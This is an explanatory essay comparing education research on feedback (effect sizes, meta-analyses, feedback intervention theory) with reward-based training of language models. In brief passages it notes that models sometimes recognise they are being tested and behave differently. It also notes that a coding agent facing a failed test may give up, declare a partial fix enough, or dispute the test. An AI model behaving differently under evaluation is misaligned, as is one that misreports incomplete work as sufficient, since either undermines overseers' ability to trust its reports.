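# What education research on feedback effectiveness can and cannot tell us about training AI

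## How feedback is studied in education and how models are trained with rewards

Feedback in education is information about how well a learner is doing, such as a mark on an essay, a tick beside a sum, or a teacher's comment in the margin. Psychologists and education researchers have measured its effects for about a century. On average it helps, but the effects vary widely, and some feedback leaves learners worse off than if they had received none.

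Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, also use a kind of feedback. A model first learns to predict text from an enormous amount of writing. Its developers then give it tasks, score its attempts, and adjust it to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. They call this stage reinforcement learning and the score a reward.

Whether research on students applies directly to training models depends on how each process works, because "feedback" can mean either a comment that a pupil reads or a number used in a calculation.

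### How researchers measure feedback

A feedback intervention is information about a learner's performance that an outside agent deliberately gives the learner. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) is a large review of the field organized around this idea. *The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley, 2007) uses a wider definition, under which a book or the learner's own experience can also be the source. The narrower definition suits experiments because a researcher can give a message to some learners and withhold it from others.

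Feedback differs in how much information it contains. Correctness feedback indicates only whether an answer is right or wrong, while elaborated feedback adds an explanation, a hint or a worked solution. Feedback also differs in whether it concerns the final result (outcome feedback) or the steps that led to it (process feedback).

To find out whether feedback works, researchers need to know how the same learners would have done without it. A controlled comparison approximates this by splitting learners into two groups, ideally at random, giving feedback to only one, and setting both the same test. If the assignment was random, a large difference in scores suggests that the feedback had an effect. A simpler design tests a single group before and after feedback, but it also counts gains from ordinary teaching, practice and familiarity with the test as effects of feedback. This seems to inflate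 the estimates substantially. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) found an average effect of 0.63 in before-and-after studies and 0.42 in studies with a control group.

Those numbers are effect sizes. An effect size (d) is the difference between the average scores of two groups, divided by the spread of scores within them:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ is the average of the group that got feedback and M₂ the average of the control group. The spread, s, is the pooled standard deviation. A standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their average, and pooling combines the figures for the two groups, of sizes n₁ and n₂:

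s = √[ ((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) ]

If students who got feedback average 71 points on a 100-point test, control students average 60, and the standard deviation is 20 in both groups, then the effect size is d = 11/20 = 0.55. Wisniewski and colleagues calculate that at this effect size, 70% of scores in the feedback group lie above the control average, compared with 50% if feedback had no effect. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare results from a spelling test out of 20 with those from an exam out of 100. However, the same 11-point difference would give d = 1.1 in a class with a standard deviation of 10, even though the students learned no more.

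A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise studies, which are usually the large ones. Each study's weight is proportional to the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard error), so a study with a standard error of 0.1 counts four times as much as one with a standard error of 0.2. If the precise study found d = 0.2 and the imprecise one d = 0.7, the weighted average is 0.30, compared with a plain average of 0.45.

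This calculation assumes that all the studies measured one true effect and that their results differ only by chance. Feedback studies plainly don't fit this assumption, since they range from kindergarten children to university professors and from handstands to foreign languages. A random-effects model accounts for this by adding an estimate of the real variation between studies to each study's own variance. This makes the weights more equal, so small studies have more influence. Wisniewski and colleagues report an overall average of 0.48 with this model and say the simpler one would have given 0.41.

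A moderator is a feature of the feedback, the task or the learner that makes the effect larger or smaller. Meta-analysts look for moderators by sorting studies into groups and comparing the averages. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the studies were not assigned to groups at random, so the groups may differ in other ways. For example, experiments with detailed comments may also have had older pupils or easier tests. To show that a feature causes a difference, an experimenter must vary only that feature within one study. Publication adds another bias. Wisniewski and colleagues found an average effect of 0.49 in journal articles and 0.36 in dissertations, and they suspect that low or negative effects are less likely to reach a journal.

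### Four levels of feedback

Much of the later literature turns on one possible moderator, the thing that the feedback is about. Hattie and Timperley distinguish four levels:

- Task feedback concerns whether the work is right or complete. One of their examples is "You need to include more about the Treaty of Versailles."
- Process feedback concerns how the learner went about the task. A teacher might advise a student to rework a page with a strategy that the class discussed earlier.
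- Self-regulation feedback concerns how learners monitor and direct their own work. A teacher might remind a student that she already knows how an argument should open, and ask her to check her first paragraph for it.
- Self feedback concerns the learner as a person, as in "You are a great student."

Hattie and Timperley judge self feedback the least effective because it is too often unrelated to how the learner did on the task. They consider process and self-regulation feedback the most powerful for deep understanding. They say task feedback works well when the learner can use it to improve a strategy, but that this happens too rarely. Teachers often mix the levels. For example, "Good boy, that is correct" both praises the child and evaluates the answer, and Hattie and Timperley argue that the praise makes the task feedback less effective.

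In this scheme, a reward of 1 or 0 for a model's final answer is task-level feedback, and about the least informative kind possible.

### One step of training

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. In this sense the model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, and training changes those numbers.

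*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a now widespread way of doing this, group relative policy optimization. *OR Else* (2026) traces its later use, at larger scale, in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In outline, one step goes as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A checking program or a scoring model gives each answer a reward.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The difference is the answer's advantage.
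4. The program changes the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative advantage become less probable.

The last operation needs a rule for which weights to move and how far. The goal is to raise the expected reward J(θ), where θ stands for all the weights together. Policy gradient methods, the family to which this one belongs, estimate the direction in which J rises fastest:

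∇J(θ) = E[ A · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here x is the question, y is an answer sampled from the model, π(y | x) is the probability of that answer under the current weights, and A is its advantage. E is the average over sampled answers. Moving the weights in the direction ∇ log π(y | x) makes y more probable. Multiplying by A scales the move and reverses it when A is negative. The logarithm for a whole answer is a sum with one term per token. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) writes the formula with this sum and, when the reward comes only at the end, gives every token in the answer the same advantage.

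Suppose the model attempts a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each wrong answer has an advantage of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25.

A toy policy with one adjustable number shows the effect. The number is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer against a wrong one, and it starts at a value that gives the right answer a probability of 25%. Averaged over the eight attempts, the formula gives a gradient of 0.1875, three quarters of it from the two correct answers. A step of size 1 along that gradient raises the probability to about 29%. Steps in real training are far smaller. A real model also uses the same weights for every question, so training on one question changes its answers to others. Developers rely on this to improve the model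 on problems it has never seen, but it also means that they cannot confine the effect of a mistaken reward to the question where it arose.

Policy gradients do not strictly require subtracting the average reward. With raw rewards of 1 and 0, only the two correct answers, and not the six wrong ones, would change the weights. Subtracting the average makes individual updates less noisy without changing their expected direction. The expected direction stays the same because probabilities must add up to 1, so giving every possible answer an equal bonus cannot raise all of their probabilities.

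The standard version of the method also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantages become about +1.7 and −0.6. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that when nearly all attempts get the same reward, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it makes the advantages larger. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the division, as the example above does.

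If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, they score the same, so every advantage is zero and the rewards produce no update. This happens in about 10% of groups when a model solves a problem a quarter of the time, and in about 92% when its success rate is 1%. Hübotter and colleagues describe learning as stalling in this situation. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to try out more questions than the training step needs and keep only those whose attempts differ in reward.

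A teacher who marks a sum as wrong can write the right answer beside it, but a reward of 0 doesn't include the right answer. A model trained with such rewards can start to improve only from a better answer that it happened to produce itself.

### Where rewards come from

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives the usual form, which is 1 if the answer matches a known solution and 0 otherwise. For mathematics, the checker can be a program that compares expressions. For code, it can be a set of unit tests, short programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected output. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) calls reinforcement learning with such rewards the standard approach to this stage of training and mentions strong results in mathematics, science and programming.

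Most writing has no answer key. For a summary or a letter of condolence, developers can use a reward model, a second model that learns from human comparisons to predict which output people would prefer. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number, and its developers adjust it until the gaps between numbers fit the choices that people made. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

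1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two numbers. A gap of 1 corresponds to a preference of about 73%. The finished reward model can then score millions of answers that no person has read.

Developers have recently added rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how a language model judges an answer on each criterion and a program combines the judgments into one number. Rubrics extend training to open-ended tasks but make it depend heavily on the judge. The same paper notes that even a perfect check of correctness doesn't determine what else to reward, such as style or length, or by how much, so someone has to decide that beforehand.

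### Reading feedback and changing weights

Feedback can affect a model in two ways. The model can read it as text, which is called in-context feedback and by itself leaves the weights unchanged, or developers can use it to change the weights. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by how long the effect lasts. A message that step 3 contains an error can change the answer in progress, but the model starts its next task unchanged. If developers instead train the model on a judgment that one response is better than another, the weights change, which affects every later conversation.

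Their example is a coding agent, a model that works on software largely by itself. The agent writes a fix, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises, all in text. If developers later collect the successful and failed attempts and train on them, the same episode also changes the model's weights. Software can make in-context feedback last longer by saving notes and inserting them into later tasks, but the model has to read the notes again each time.

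Students have no such division. A pupil may understand a comment, act on it and remember it next month without a separate step to make it last. A finding from education may therefore apply to one of a model's channels and have little to do with the other. For example, research on how the wording of a comment affects revision has an obvious parallel in text that a model reads, but no direct parallel in a weight update for which the grader supplies only a number. Developers can also combine the channels by turning text feedback into weight changes, as Hübotter and colleagues do.

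### The law of effect

The two fields resemble each other partly because they have a common origin. In *Animal Intelligence*, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike (1911) set out a general law of learning after years of experiments with animals. In the best-known experiments, he shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pulled a string or pressed a platform. The cats clawed at everything until something worked. They escaped faster over repeated trials, in one case cutting their time from 300 seconds to 6 or 7.

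Under Thorndike's law of effect, when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation and are more likely when it recurs. Responses followed by discomfort become less likely. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the larger the change.

The policy gradient has the same structure. The question corresponds to the situation, the sampled answers to the responses, and a positive or negative advantage to satisfaction or discomfort. The size of the advantage determines how far the probabilities move. Thorndike located the change in the synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and wrote that "The learning of an animal is an instinct of its neurones." In 1948 Alan Turing described a design for a machine with a "pleasure-pain system" that would learn in a similar way. In the 1970s Harry Klopf proposed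 that single neurons follow a version of the law of effect, and researchers who set out to examine his proposal went on to develop much of modern reinforcement learning.

Education researchers have moved away from treating feedback as an input that mechanically produces an output. Hattie and Timperley reject that view, drawing on the psychologist Raymond Kulhavy, who argued in 1977 that feedback does not necessarily reinforce anything, because learners can accept, modify or reject it. A student may think the teacher is wrong, or may not care about the mark. The policy gradient formula has no term for such a decision. In ordinary training, the reward is not part of the model's input and only multiplies a change to the weights. The model's behavior still affects training, because training can reinforce only the answers that the model samples.

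A reward does not have to be pleasant, either. Thorndike defined a satisfying state of affairs by behavior, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain and preserve. A developer can assign a reward of 1 without knowing or assuming anything about the model's states.

### When a finding about people has a counterpart in models

Common ancestry is a poor reason to carry a result from classrooms to computers. A finding about people has a counterpart in models when the cause behind it is also present in the training of models. Three questions decide the matter:

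1. What causes the finding in people?
2. Does that cause exist in the training of models, and in which channel?
3. Has anyone tested it on models?

Where the cause is present but nobody has run the test, the finding is a reasonable hypothesis about models and no more than that.

Feedback can fail for students and models in similar ways but for different reasons. Hattie and Timperley report that feedback works best on faulty interpretations and does little for a learner who does not understand the material at all. Kulhavy's explanation is that such students cannot relate the new information to anything they already know. In group-relative training, a problem that the model always fails also produces no update, but this is because training subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, which leaves eight zeros when eight rewards are equal. The same happens when all eight answers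 are correct. The stall that Hübotter and colleagues describe is therefore not evidence for or against Kulhavy's explanation. The remedies also differ. The student needs more instruction before feedback can help, whereas the training program needs only some difference in reward between attempts. If the checker gives partial credit, say for the share of unit tests that a program passes, eight wrong answers can earn eight different rewards, and the weights change again.

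## Why feedback sometimes lowers performance

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists considered it settled that feedback helps. As late as 1988, researchers studying workplace productivity called this "one of the most accepted principles in psychology." In their short 1998 article *Feedback Interventions*, Kluger and DeNisi trace the belief mainly to two people.

According to Thorndike's law of effect, feedback should improve performance if hearing "right" works as a reward and hearing "wrong" works as a punishment. In 1956, R. B. Ammons reviewed fifty years of studies and concluded that people learn more and are more motivated when they know their results.

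Both men had seen evidence to the contrary. Thorndike wrote in 1913 that school grades can impede learning. The psychologist Sidney Pressey had tested a machine that showed students at once whether their multiple-choice answers were right. He reported that it improved learning in most cases but reduced it in others, such as Russian vocabulary. Ammons discussed the machine but mentioned only the improvements. He also took people's liking for feedback as a sign that it makes them perform better. Kluger and DeNisi object that wanting feedback is different from wanting to perform better.

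### How often feedback does harm

*The effects of feedback interventions on performance* measured the problem using 607 comparisons from 131 papers, with 23,663 observations in total. Each study had to measure performance, include at least ten participants and compare people who received feedback with a control group. Kluger and DeNisi excluded studies that didn't test feedback by itself. For example, if one group received both feedback and a harder goal and the other received neither, nobody could tell which of the two made the difference. Many of the included studies took place outside classrooms.

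Feedback helped on average (d = 0.41), but in more than 38% of the comparisons, people who got feedback did worse than people who did not.

Some of those losses must be due to chance. The average comparison had only about 39 observations, and in a group that small a few weak performers can make a real benefit look like a loss. But Kluger and DeNisi estimated that sampling error alone would produce a variance of 0.09 in the effects, while the actual variance was 0.97, more than ten times as large.

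If feedback always had a true effect of 0.41 and results differed only by sampling error, the variance would be 0.09, the standard deviation would be 0.3, and about 9% of comparisons would come out negative. The observed share is four times that. If the remaining variance of 0.88 reflects real differences and the true effects follow a bell curve, about a third of them are below zero.

Messages about failure and messages about success had similar effects on average, so bad news does not explain the losses either. The losses also do not depend on a few odd results. Hattie and Timperley quote figures for a smaller set of 470 effects from the same review, where the average effect was 0.38 and 32% of effects were negative. However, the 131 papers averaged between four and five comparisons each, and comparisons from one laboratory with one task tend to resemble each other, so the 607 effects provide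 less evidence than 607 independent effects would.

### Later estimates of the average

In 2007 Hattie and Timperley published a much higher average effect, 0.79. They compared it with 0.40, Hattie's figure for the typical effect of anything schools do, and ranked feedback among the five to ten strongest influences on achievement. The 0.79 comes from a meta-synthesis, which averages the results of existing meta-analyses without going back to the original experiments.

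The figure is hard to reconstruct even from the article. Hattie and Timperley list thirteen results from the meta-analyses behind it, ranging from 0.12 for teachers' praise to 1.24 for pupils in special education. The unweighted average is 0.53. For the twelve results with a count of effects, the average weighted by that count is 0.45. The counts add up to 911 effects, but the text refers to 6,972. Some of the thirteen results also measure something other than the benefit of feedback. One compares immediate with delayed feedback, so both groups received some, and another concerns the ratings students give their teachers.

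Robert Slavin, who directed a center for research on school reform at Johns Hopkins University, objected to the quality of the experiments in these meta-analyses. He recounts in *John Hattie Is Still ‘Wrong’* (2018) that he went through the individual studies in every one of the meta-analyses he could find with an average above 0.40. He found many tiny, brief laboratory studies, studies without control groups, studies that ignored how much pupils knew at the start, and tests that the researchers had written themselves. Such tests tend to favor the group that got feedback because they can cover exactly what the feedback covered. By Slavin's account, Hattie responded that he had set out to review meta-analyses, not individual studies. Slavin replied that a meta-analysis "cannot be any better than the studies it contains."

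Hattie then helped to redo the work in a 2020 meta-analysis with Wisniewski and colleagues. They found 732 original studies in 32 earlier meta-analyses and kept 435, with 994 effects and about 61,000 participants. Each study they kept had to come from an educational setting, report an outcome related to learning, and contain enough data to calculate an effect size.

Wisniewski and colleagues first found an average effect size of 0.55, with 17% of effects negative. The largest values came from a meta-analysis of music as a reward for learning. Its author had calculated four effect sizes from one experiment with 80 participants and a mathematics test, and the largest was 11.98. On a 100-point test with a standard deviation of 20, that would be a gap of about 240 points. The paper reporting the experiment gave no standard deviations, so Wisniewski and colleagues could not work out where the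 number came from, and the meta-analysis's author did not answer their inquiry. They removed 35 extreme values, 3.5% of the total, and the average fell to 0.48.

They give several possible reasons for the drop from 0.79 to 0.48:

- Double counting. A study that appears in three meta-analyses enters a meta-synthesis three times. Wisniewski and colleagues counted each study once.
- Weighting. Hattie's method gave every meta-analysis the same weight whatever its size. The new analysis weighted each effect by its precision.
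- Selection. The new analysis left out studies from outside education, studies without learning outcomes and studies with missing data.

They think selection mattered most. When they recalculated the averages of the older meta-analyses from the original studies, 21 of 24 roughly matched the published figures, and the other three published figures were too high. Their choice of a random-effects model cannot explain the drop, because the simpler model would have given an even lower average.

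Even 0.48 probably overestimates the causal effect of feedback, because about a quarter of the effect sizes come from before-and-after comparisons. The controlled studies alone give 0.42, which is close to the 0.41 from 1996, but the two reviews share some studies, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks.

Leaving out unpublished failures may inflate the average further. Researchers can check for this with a funnel plot, which sets each study's effect against its size. Large studies should cluster near the average and small ones should scatter on both sides, forming an upside-down funnel. If researchers don't publish small studies with poor results, one side of the funnel thins out. Wisniewski and colleagues found a lopsided funnel for journal articles and no clear asymmetry for dissertations, which also had the lower average. This fits publication bias but doesn't prove it, because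 small studies may also use more intensive feedback, and a modest asymmetry would be hard to see with only 116 effects from dissertations.

The lowest recent estimate comes from *The impact of Feedback on student attainment* (2021), a stricter review by the EPPI-Centre, a research group that specializes in systematic reviews. The review included only studies published since 2000 in which feedback was the only intervention and the pupils were aged 5 to 18. It covered 51 studies with about 14,400 pupils, and 40 of them assigned pupils at random. Among the studies with a low or moderate risk of bias, the average effect was 0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.25. An effect of 0.17 puts about 57% of the feedback group above the control group's average, compared with 79% for an effect of 0.79.

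The 0.17 figure often measures extra or different feedback against the ordinary kind, because many control pupils in these studies had their usual lessons, which normally include some feedback. It therefore doesn't show how much feedback in general is worth. Wisniewski and colleagues also drew on much older research, with half of their effects dating from 1985 or before. Still, a school considering a new feedback scheme should expect a gain nearer to 0.17 than to 0.79.

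### How much the results vary

Meta-analysts measure disagreement between studies with a statistic called Q. For each study, they take the distance between its effect dᵢ and the overall average d̄, square it, and divide by the study's sampling variance σᵢ²:

Q = Σ (dᵢ − d̄)² / σᵢ²

If k results differ only by chance, Q should be about k − 1. Any excess points to real differences, and I² expresses this excess as a share of the total:

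I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

After removing extreme values, Wisniewski and colleagues had 959 effects with a Q of 5,771, compared with the 958 expected by chance, so I² was 83%. In the EPPI-Centre's narrower selection, Q was 66 compared with an expected 37, so I² was 44%.

Sorting the studies into groups did little to reduce the variation. Wisniewski and colleagues tried six moderators, including the study design, the kind of outcome and the amount of information in the feedback. Some of the group averages differed a good deal, but most of the larger groups still had an I² of around 80%, so these moderators explain only part of why feedback helps in one study and hurts in another. Fifty researchers met in Germany in 2025 to discuss the field. Their report, *The Future of Feedback* (Meyer, Köller and colleagues, 2026), describes mixed results and no clear consensus on what makes feedback effective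 across settings. Some participants warned against treating the meta-analyses as conclusive, and there were calls for a large international trial, registered in advance, that would test different kinds of feedback at many sites.

The share of harmful effects is uncertain too. Wisniewski and colleagues found that 17% of effects were harmful, while the 1996 review found more than 38%. The later analysis left out studies from outside education and included before-and-after designs, in which ordinary progress can hide harm from the feedback. Both percentages count the average results of groups, so neither is the probability that a given comment will hurt a given student.

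### Why an effect size does not carry over to models

One of these averages, such as 0.42 standard deviations, cannot meaningfully predict how much feedback will improve a model. The standard deviation in a school study measures how much pupils differ from one another, and a single model has no equivalent variation.

A developer could use some other spread, but the effect size would depend entirely on which one. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a set of problems from 25% to 29%. Each attempt scores 0 or 1, so at a 25% success rate the scores have a standard deviation of 0.43, and the effect size is 0.04/0.43, or about 0.09. If the developer repeats the training ten times and the final success rates have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the same improvement measured against that spread has an effect size of 4. Neither figure is comparable with the 0.42 for a class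 of pupils.

The control groups also differ. Pupils without feedback still attend lessons, practice and talk to each other, so d measures what feedback adds to those activities. During reinforcement learning, a model without rewards does not change at all. Developers can save an exact copy of the model before training and later test both versions on the same problems. This avoids the main fault of before-and-after studies in schools, but it only compares training with no training.

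The amount of feedback also differs, since a school experiment might involve a few rounds of comments, whereas a training run can involve millions of scored answers. And with an I² of 83%, the effect size is too variable to carry over even from one classroom to the next. A cause might carry over, so it is more useful to ask why feedback sometimes lowers people's performance.

### Feedback intervention theory

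Kluger and DeNisi's explanation starts from control theory, the study of systems that correct their own errors. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a setting and turns on the heating when the room is too cold. Feedback intervention theory adds to this what psychologists know about people's attention. In outline:

1. People compare feedback with a standard, such as a goal. A gap between the two prompts them to act.
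2. Attention is limited. People hold many standards at once, and only the gaps that they attend to affect what they do.
3. Feedback moves attention. After receiving a message, a person is likely to be thinking about something different from before.

*The effects of feedback interventions on performance* distinguishes three levels of attention. The lowest is learning the details of the task, the middle is motivation to do the task, and the highest concerns matters beyond the task, including the self. For example, if a teacher tells a girl practicing fractions that she added the denominators, the girl will probably think about denominators. If she learns that she got 6 out of 10 and needs 8, she may think about working harder. If she hears that she is the weakest in the class, she may think about what sort of person she is and what the others think of her. Kluger and DeNisi predicted that feedback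 would work less well as attention moved up these levels, away from the task and toward the self.

They argue that thinking about oneself can lower performance because it uses up mental capacity that the task needs and stirs up emotions that can interfere with the work. The damage should therefore be greatest on difficult tasks, where people have no capacity to spare. On simple tasks, thinking about oneself might even help, just as people often do easy things faster when someone is watching.

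A small experiment at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem suggests that such pressure can have opposite effects on different parts of the same task. Participants had to pick which of three lights was farthest from the other two, lift a finger from a key and hit the target. When an experimenter sat beside them, they moved to the target faster but took slightly longer to lift the finger. The slowing was not statistically significant, so it is only a hint that an audience helps the movement and hinders the decision. If feedback works similarly, one overall score could hide both effects.

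Noticing a gap does not determine what a person does about it. There are four ways to close one. A student who aimed for 80 points and got 55 can:

- change his behavior, by studying more or differently;
- lower the standard, by deciding that 55 is good enough;
- abandon the standard, by dropping the subject or no longer caring about it;
- reject the message, by deciding that the test was unfair.

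All four get rid of the discomfort, but only a change in behavior can raise the next score, and only if the new way of studying is better than the old one. Hattie and Timperley also describe students who mix a goal with so many others that they can always point to one they have met. People are more likely to choose effort when the goal is clear, they are committed to it and they believe they can reach it. Success can also reduce effort, because a student who aimed for 80 and got 95 can close that gap by easing off.

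Daumiller and Meyer (2026), in *Advancing feedback research in educational psychology*, divide the student's part into finer steps. The
learner has to notice the feedback, read it, make sense of it and accept it before acting on it. That last step can still fail, for example because the student lacks the skill to carry out the advice. Students with high anxiety about mathematics may disengage from a correction instead of using it. Meyer and colleagues report that many students do not engage with the feedback they receive. They mention a study in which negative feedback made students feel threatened and less confident in their abilities, and the students did not use it.

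### The evidence for the theory

Kluger and DeNisi tested the theory by sorting their effects according to features that should direct attention to the self or to the task. Hattie and Timperley reproduce the results. Feedback designed to discourage the recipient had an average effect of −0.14, compared with 0.33 for other feedback. An effect of −0.14 means that about 44% of the people who got the feedback scored above the control group's average, so recipients did slightly worse on average than they would have without it. The average effect was 0.08 when the situation posed a strong threat to self-esteem and 0.47 when it posed little threat. Feedback with praise also did worse than feedback without it, which fits the theory because praise can also turn attention to the self.

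Other comparisons point the same way. Feedback from a computer had an average effect of 0.41, against 0.23 for other feedback, perhaps because people worry less about being judged by a machine. The average was 0.03 on very complex tasks and 0.55 on simple ones, as one would expect if difficult work leaves no spare capacity for worrying. As Kluger and DeNisi point out, the people who most need feedback may therefore benefit from it least. Feedback also had a larger effect when paired with difficult goals (0.51) than with easy or vague ones (0.30). Kluger and DeNisi therefore recommend combining feedback with clear goals, since a goal set beforehand gives people something other than their opinion of themselves to compare the feedback with.

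This is decent but indirect support, because the review compared features of the feedback and the situation, and nobody measured where participants' attention went. A discouraging message may do harm because it turns people's thoughts to themselves, but it may also contain less usable advice or make people decide the task isn't worth the effort. The review also includes only 49 effects for discouraging feedback. A strong test would give everyone the same correction, add a threatening remark for a random half, and measure both what people were thinking about and how well they did.

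Kluger and DeNisi called their theory preliminary and admitted that it leaves much unexplained. They could not explain why feedback on playing tennis should work differently from feedback on managing employees, beyond a rough distinction between simple and complex tasks. The theory also deals mostly with motivation, so it explains more about how hard people try than about what they learn.

### The same steps in a weight update

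When rewards change a model's weights, the training program, rather than the model, compares each attempt's score with a standard. In group-relative training, that standard is the model's own average on the question, which falls when the model does badly. A student who lowered his standard after every bad mark might soon stop improving, but a low average doesn't hold back training in this way, because the program uses only the differences between scores in the group. If four attempts score 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, the best one has an advantage of +0.15. It would have the same advantage if all four scores were 0.6 higher.

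Limited attention has no equivalent at this step. The training program computes an update from every attempt that has a nonzero advantage, so distraction can't cause it to miss one. Language models do have a component that engineers call attention, but it calculates how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one, which has little in common with attention in the psychological sense. Training has a different limit, which is that updates for different questions can push the same weights in opposite directions, so learning one thing can make the model worse at another.

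The shift from task to self also does not occur, because the model does not read its reward. If a human grader called an answer hopeless and gave it a 0, training would use only the 0.

Of the four ways to close a gap, only a change in behavior is available to a model in training. The model cannot lower the program's standard, abandon the task or dismiss the reward as unfair, because the update is applied regardless. Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested and behave differently, which can change the answers that are scored, but they still cannot refuse the update that follows.

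Policy gradient training even comes with a limited mathematical guarantee that has no parallel in the classroom. Moving the weights a small distance η along the gradient changes the expected reward by approximately

J(θ + η∇J) − J(θ) ≈ η ‖∇J‖²

The right-hand side is a squared length multiplied by a positive number, so it cannot be negative. The toy policy from the previous section had a 25% probability of giving the right answer and a gradient of 0.1875, so a step of size 1 should raise that probability by about 0.1875², or 3.5 percentage points. The actual rise was 3.7 points. No theory of education implies that a small enough comment cannot lower a student's performance.

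The guarantee holds only if the step is small and the estimated gradient is close to the true one. If either condition fails, training can make a model worse. The guarantee also covers only the expected reward on the training questions, so performance on other tasks can fall. Most importantly, a higher reward is an improvement only if the reward measures what the developers want.

Suppose the model again solves a problem in two of eight attempts, but the checker marks one of the correct answers wrong, perhaps because it doesn't treat 0.5 and ½ as equal. The average reward is now 1/8 = 0.125. The correct answer that the checker accepted has an advantage of +0.875. The other correct answer has an advantage of −0.125, the same as the six wrong ones, so its contribution to the update makes correct answers less likely. In the toy policy, the gradient toward right answers falls by half, from 0.1875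 to about 0.094. If the checker rejects both correct answers, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. If it rejects both and accepts a wrong answer, the update moves the policy toward wrong answers.

A student whose correct answer is marked wrong can check the book, ask the teacher or ignore the mark. This ability to reject feedback makes feedback a less reliable way to improve students' work, but it also protects them from bad feedback. A model cannot reject a weight update in this way, so developers have less reason than teachers to worry about how feedback will be received and more reason to worry about whether it is correct.

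### The same steps when the model reads feedback

In-context feedback is closer to what a student receives, because the message becomes part of the text the model works from. A comment can state the standard and the gap, for example that a summary should have 100 words and has 140, and the model can use both facts when it revises. But a model that receives five comments on a draft may address only three, because nothing in the process of generating text forces it to follow the advice.

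All four human responses can show up in the model's output. When a coding agent reads an error message after its fix fails a test, it can repair the code, say that a partial fix is enough, give up on the task, or argue that the test is wrong. Arguing is sometimes correct, since tests can contain mistakes. None of these behaviors implies that the agent felt the discomfort that Kluger and DeNisi think drives people's choices.

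The self-related part of the theory is harder to apply to language models. Kluger and DeNisi's explanation is that worry uses up mental capacity and emotions get in the way, and neither is an established feature of these models. Discouraging feedback could still lower a model's performance, because models learn from human writing, in which people who have just been called incompetent often apologize, hedge or give up. A discouraging comment might make a model more likely to produce that kind of text without correcting the error. The outcome would resemble the −0.14 for discouraging feedback in people, but Kluger and DeNisi's studies would not be evidence for it, because the cause would be imitation of how people write.

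Researchers could test whether discouraging feedback lowers performance much more easily with a model than in a classroom. They could collect a few thousand failed answers, have the model revise each one under three conditions, and compare the share it repairs in each: with a correction alone, with the same correction plus a discouraging sentence, and with the same correction plus a neutral sentence of equal length. The neutral sentence is needed because any additional text might distract the model, whatever its tone. The same model would revise the same answers in every condition, so the groups could not differ in ability or temperament. Each revision would also start fresh, so a discouraging sentence in one could not affect another.

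Models also differ from students in how long a remark can affect them. A humiliating remark can stay with a child into the next school year, but a model that has only read one starts its next task without it, unless software has saved the remark. If developers later train on the conversation, they reinforce or discourage the model's answer according to the reward they assigned to it.

Kluger and DeNisi's explanation of harmful feedback doesn't apply to weight updates, because the model receives no message that it could take personally or reject. For feedback that a model reads, researchers could test the explanation, but it doesn't predict what they would find.

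## How much information the feedback carries

The most consistent finding about types of feedback is that learners gain more from an explanation than from being told only whether they are right. A pupil who sees a cross beside a sum knows that her answer is wrong, but she has to find the mistake herself. If the teacher also explains the mistake, she has less to work out. A model that receives a reward of 0 likewise gets no explanation of its mistake, so this finding is more likely than most to have a counterpart in AI training.

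### Verdicts, answers and explanations

*Effects of feedback in a computer-based learning environment on students' learning outcomes* (2015) is a meta-analysis of 40 studies in which a computer gave feedback after each question. Correctness feedback had an average effect of 0.05, close to zero, compared with 0.32 for showing the correct answer and 0.49 for elaborated feedback. If scores follow a bell curve, these effects put 52%, 63% and 69% of learners above the control group's average. Elaborated feedback had an especially large advantage on higher-order outcomes, such as applying a rule to a new problem.

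Cai and colleagues found the same order in a 2023 meta-analysis of learning with technology, including tutoring software and educational games. The meta-analysis covers 61 studies and found an overall effect of 0.44, according to EdCentral, a website that summarizes education research. Clearing House Unterricht's *Lernen in technologiegestützten Lernumgebungen* (2026) gives the average effect for each type of feedback: 0.23 for telling learners whether their answer was correct (7 studies), 0.36 for giving the correct answer (12 studies) and 0.69 for giving an explanation (14 studies).

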